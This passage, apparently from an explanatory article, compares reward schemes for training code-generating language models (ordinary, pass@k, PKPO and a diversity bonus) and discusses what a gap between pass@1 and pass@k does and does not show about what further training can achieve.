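- ordinary: every program that passes all the tests earns credit;
- pass@k: a program earns credit only if its group would have had no success without it;
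- PKPO, the method of Walder and Karkhanis: the pass@k credit, averaged over every possible group of k attempts;
- variety: the ordinary reward plus a bonus for programs that differ from the rest of their group, as measured by JPlag, a plagiarism detector.

In the running example, attempts 9 and 10 both pass every test. With all ten attempts in one group, neither would earn credit under the pass@k reward, because the group would still contain a passing attempt without it. Under the basic version of PKPO with k = 3, each earns a credit of 28/120, or 0.23, because each is the only success in 28 of the 120 possible groups of three.

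The table shows the average change from before training, in percentage points, over all the models and benchmarks.

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 |
| Pass@k | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 |
| PKPO | +7.2 | +14.9 | +15.5 |
| Variety | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 |

With the ordinary reward, the models' programs for each problem tended to become more alike, but pass@100 rose by almost 11 points. Across all pairings of a model with a problem, pass@100 rose from its starting value in 24.5% of cases and fell in 5.6%. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found on code. However, Le Bronnec and colleagues drew only 200 programs per problem, and the pass@k curves of the trained and starting models might cross at a larger k. The training and test problems also came from the same collections, so some of the gain may come from learning what each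 benchmark requires.

Training on pass@k shifts effort towards hard problems. If each attempt at a problem passes with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 10, this factor is 9.1 when p is 1% but only 0.02 when p is 50%. Making the model more reliable on problems it already solves half the time therefore raises the score very little.

Compared with the ordinary reward, PKPO led to a higher pass@100 in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other, but it led to a lower pass@1 in seven. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is about why this trade-off occurs. The variety bonus mostly avoided it. On TACO, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@100 of 68.7% with the bonus, compared with 58.5% with the ordinary reward, and a pass@1 of 30.3%, compared with 29.2%.

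Changing the reward does not always enable a model to solve new problems. Li and colleagues compared rewarding full passes with rewarding the fraction of tests passed. For 97% of the training problems, either both trained models could solve the problem or neither could.

### What a large gap shows

Milletarì and Kundu write that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training". Pass@k is calculated from a model's current success rates, and training changes those rates. How much they change depends partly on why the model fails. If a model always gives its function a different name from the one the tests call, its pass@k is zero at every k, but a little training on the right names could fix most of its failures. Another model with the same score might lack any method that solves the problems.

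Milletarì and Kundu's results resemble those of Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, by 4 to 15 points in each of the five areas of the Thinkingbox benchmark, without significantly changing its pass@5 or pass@20. They conclude that this training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, but they don't treat that as a limit on what other training could do.

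A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that the model already produces successes that a user could select or a developer could reinforce. Before Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, its pass@256 was 59 points higher than its pass@1. Over 450 training steps, pass@1 rose by less than a third of that gap.

Training can use those successes more easily when they occur more often. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 3% of the time. Larger groups would help, as would a good method of selecting the rare success. If pass@k is also close to zero, training has to start from something other than the model's own successes, such as a stronger model's solutions or credit for partial passes.
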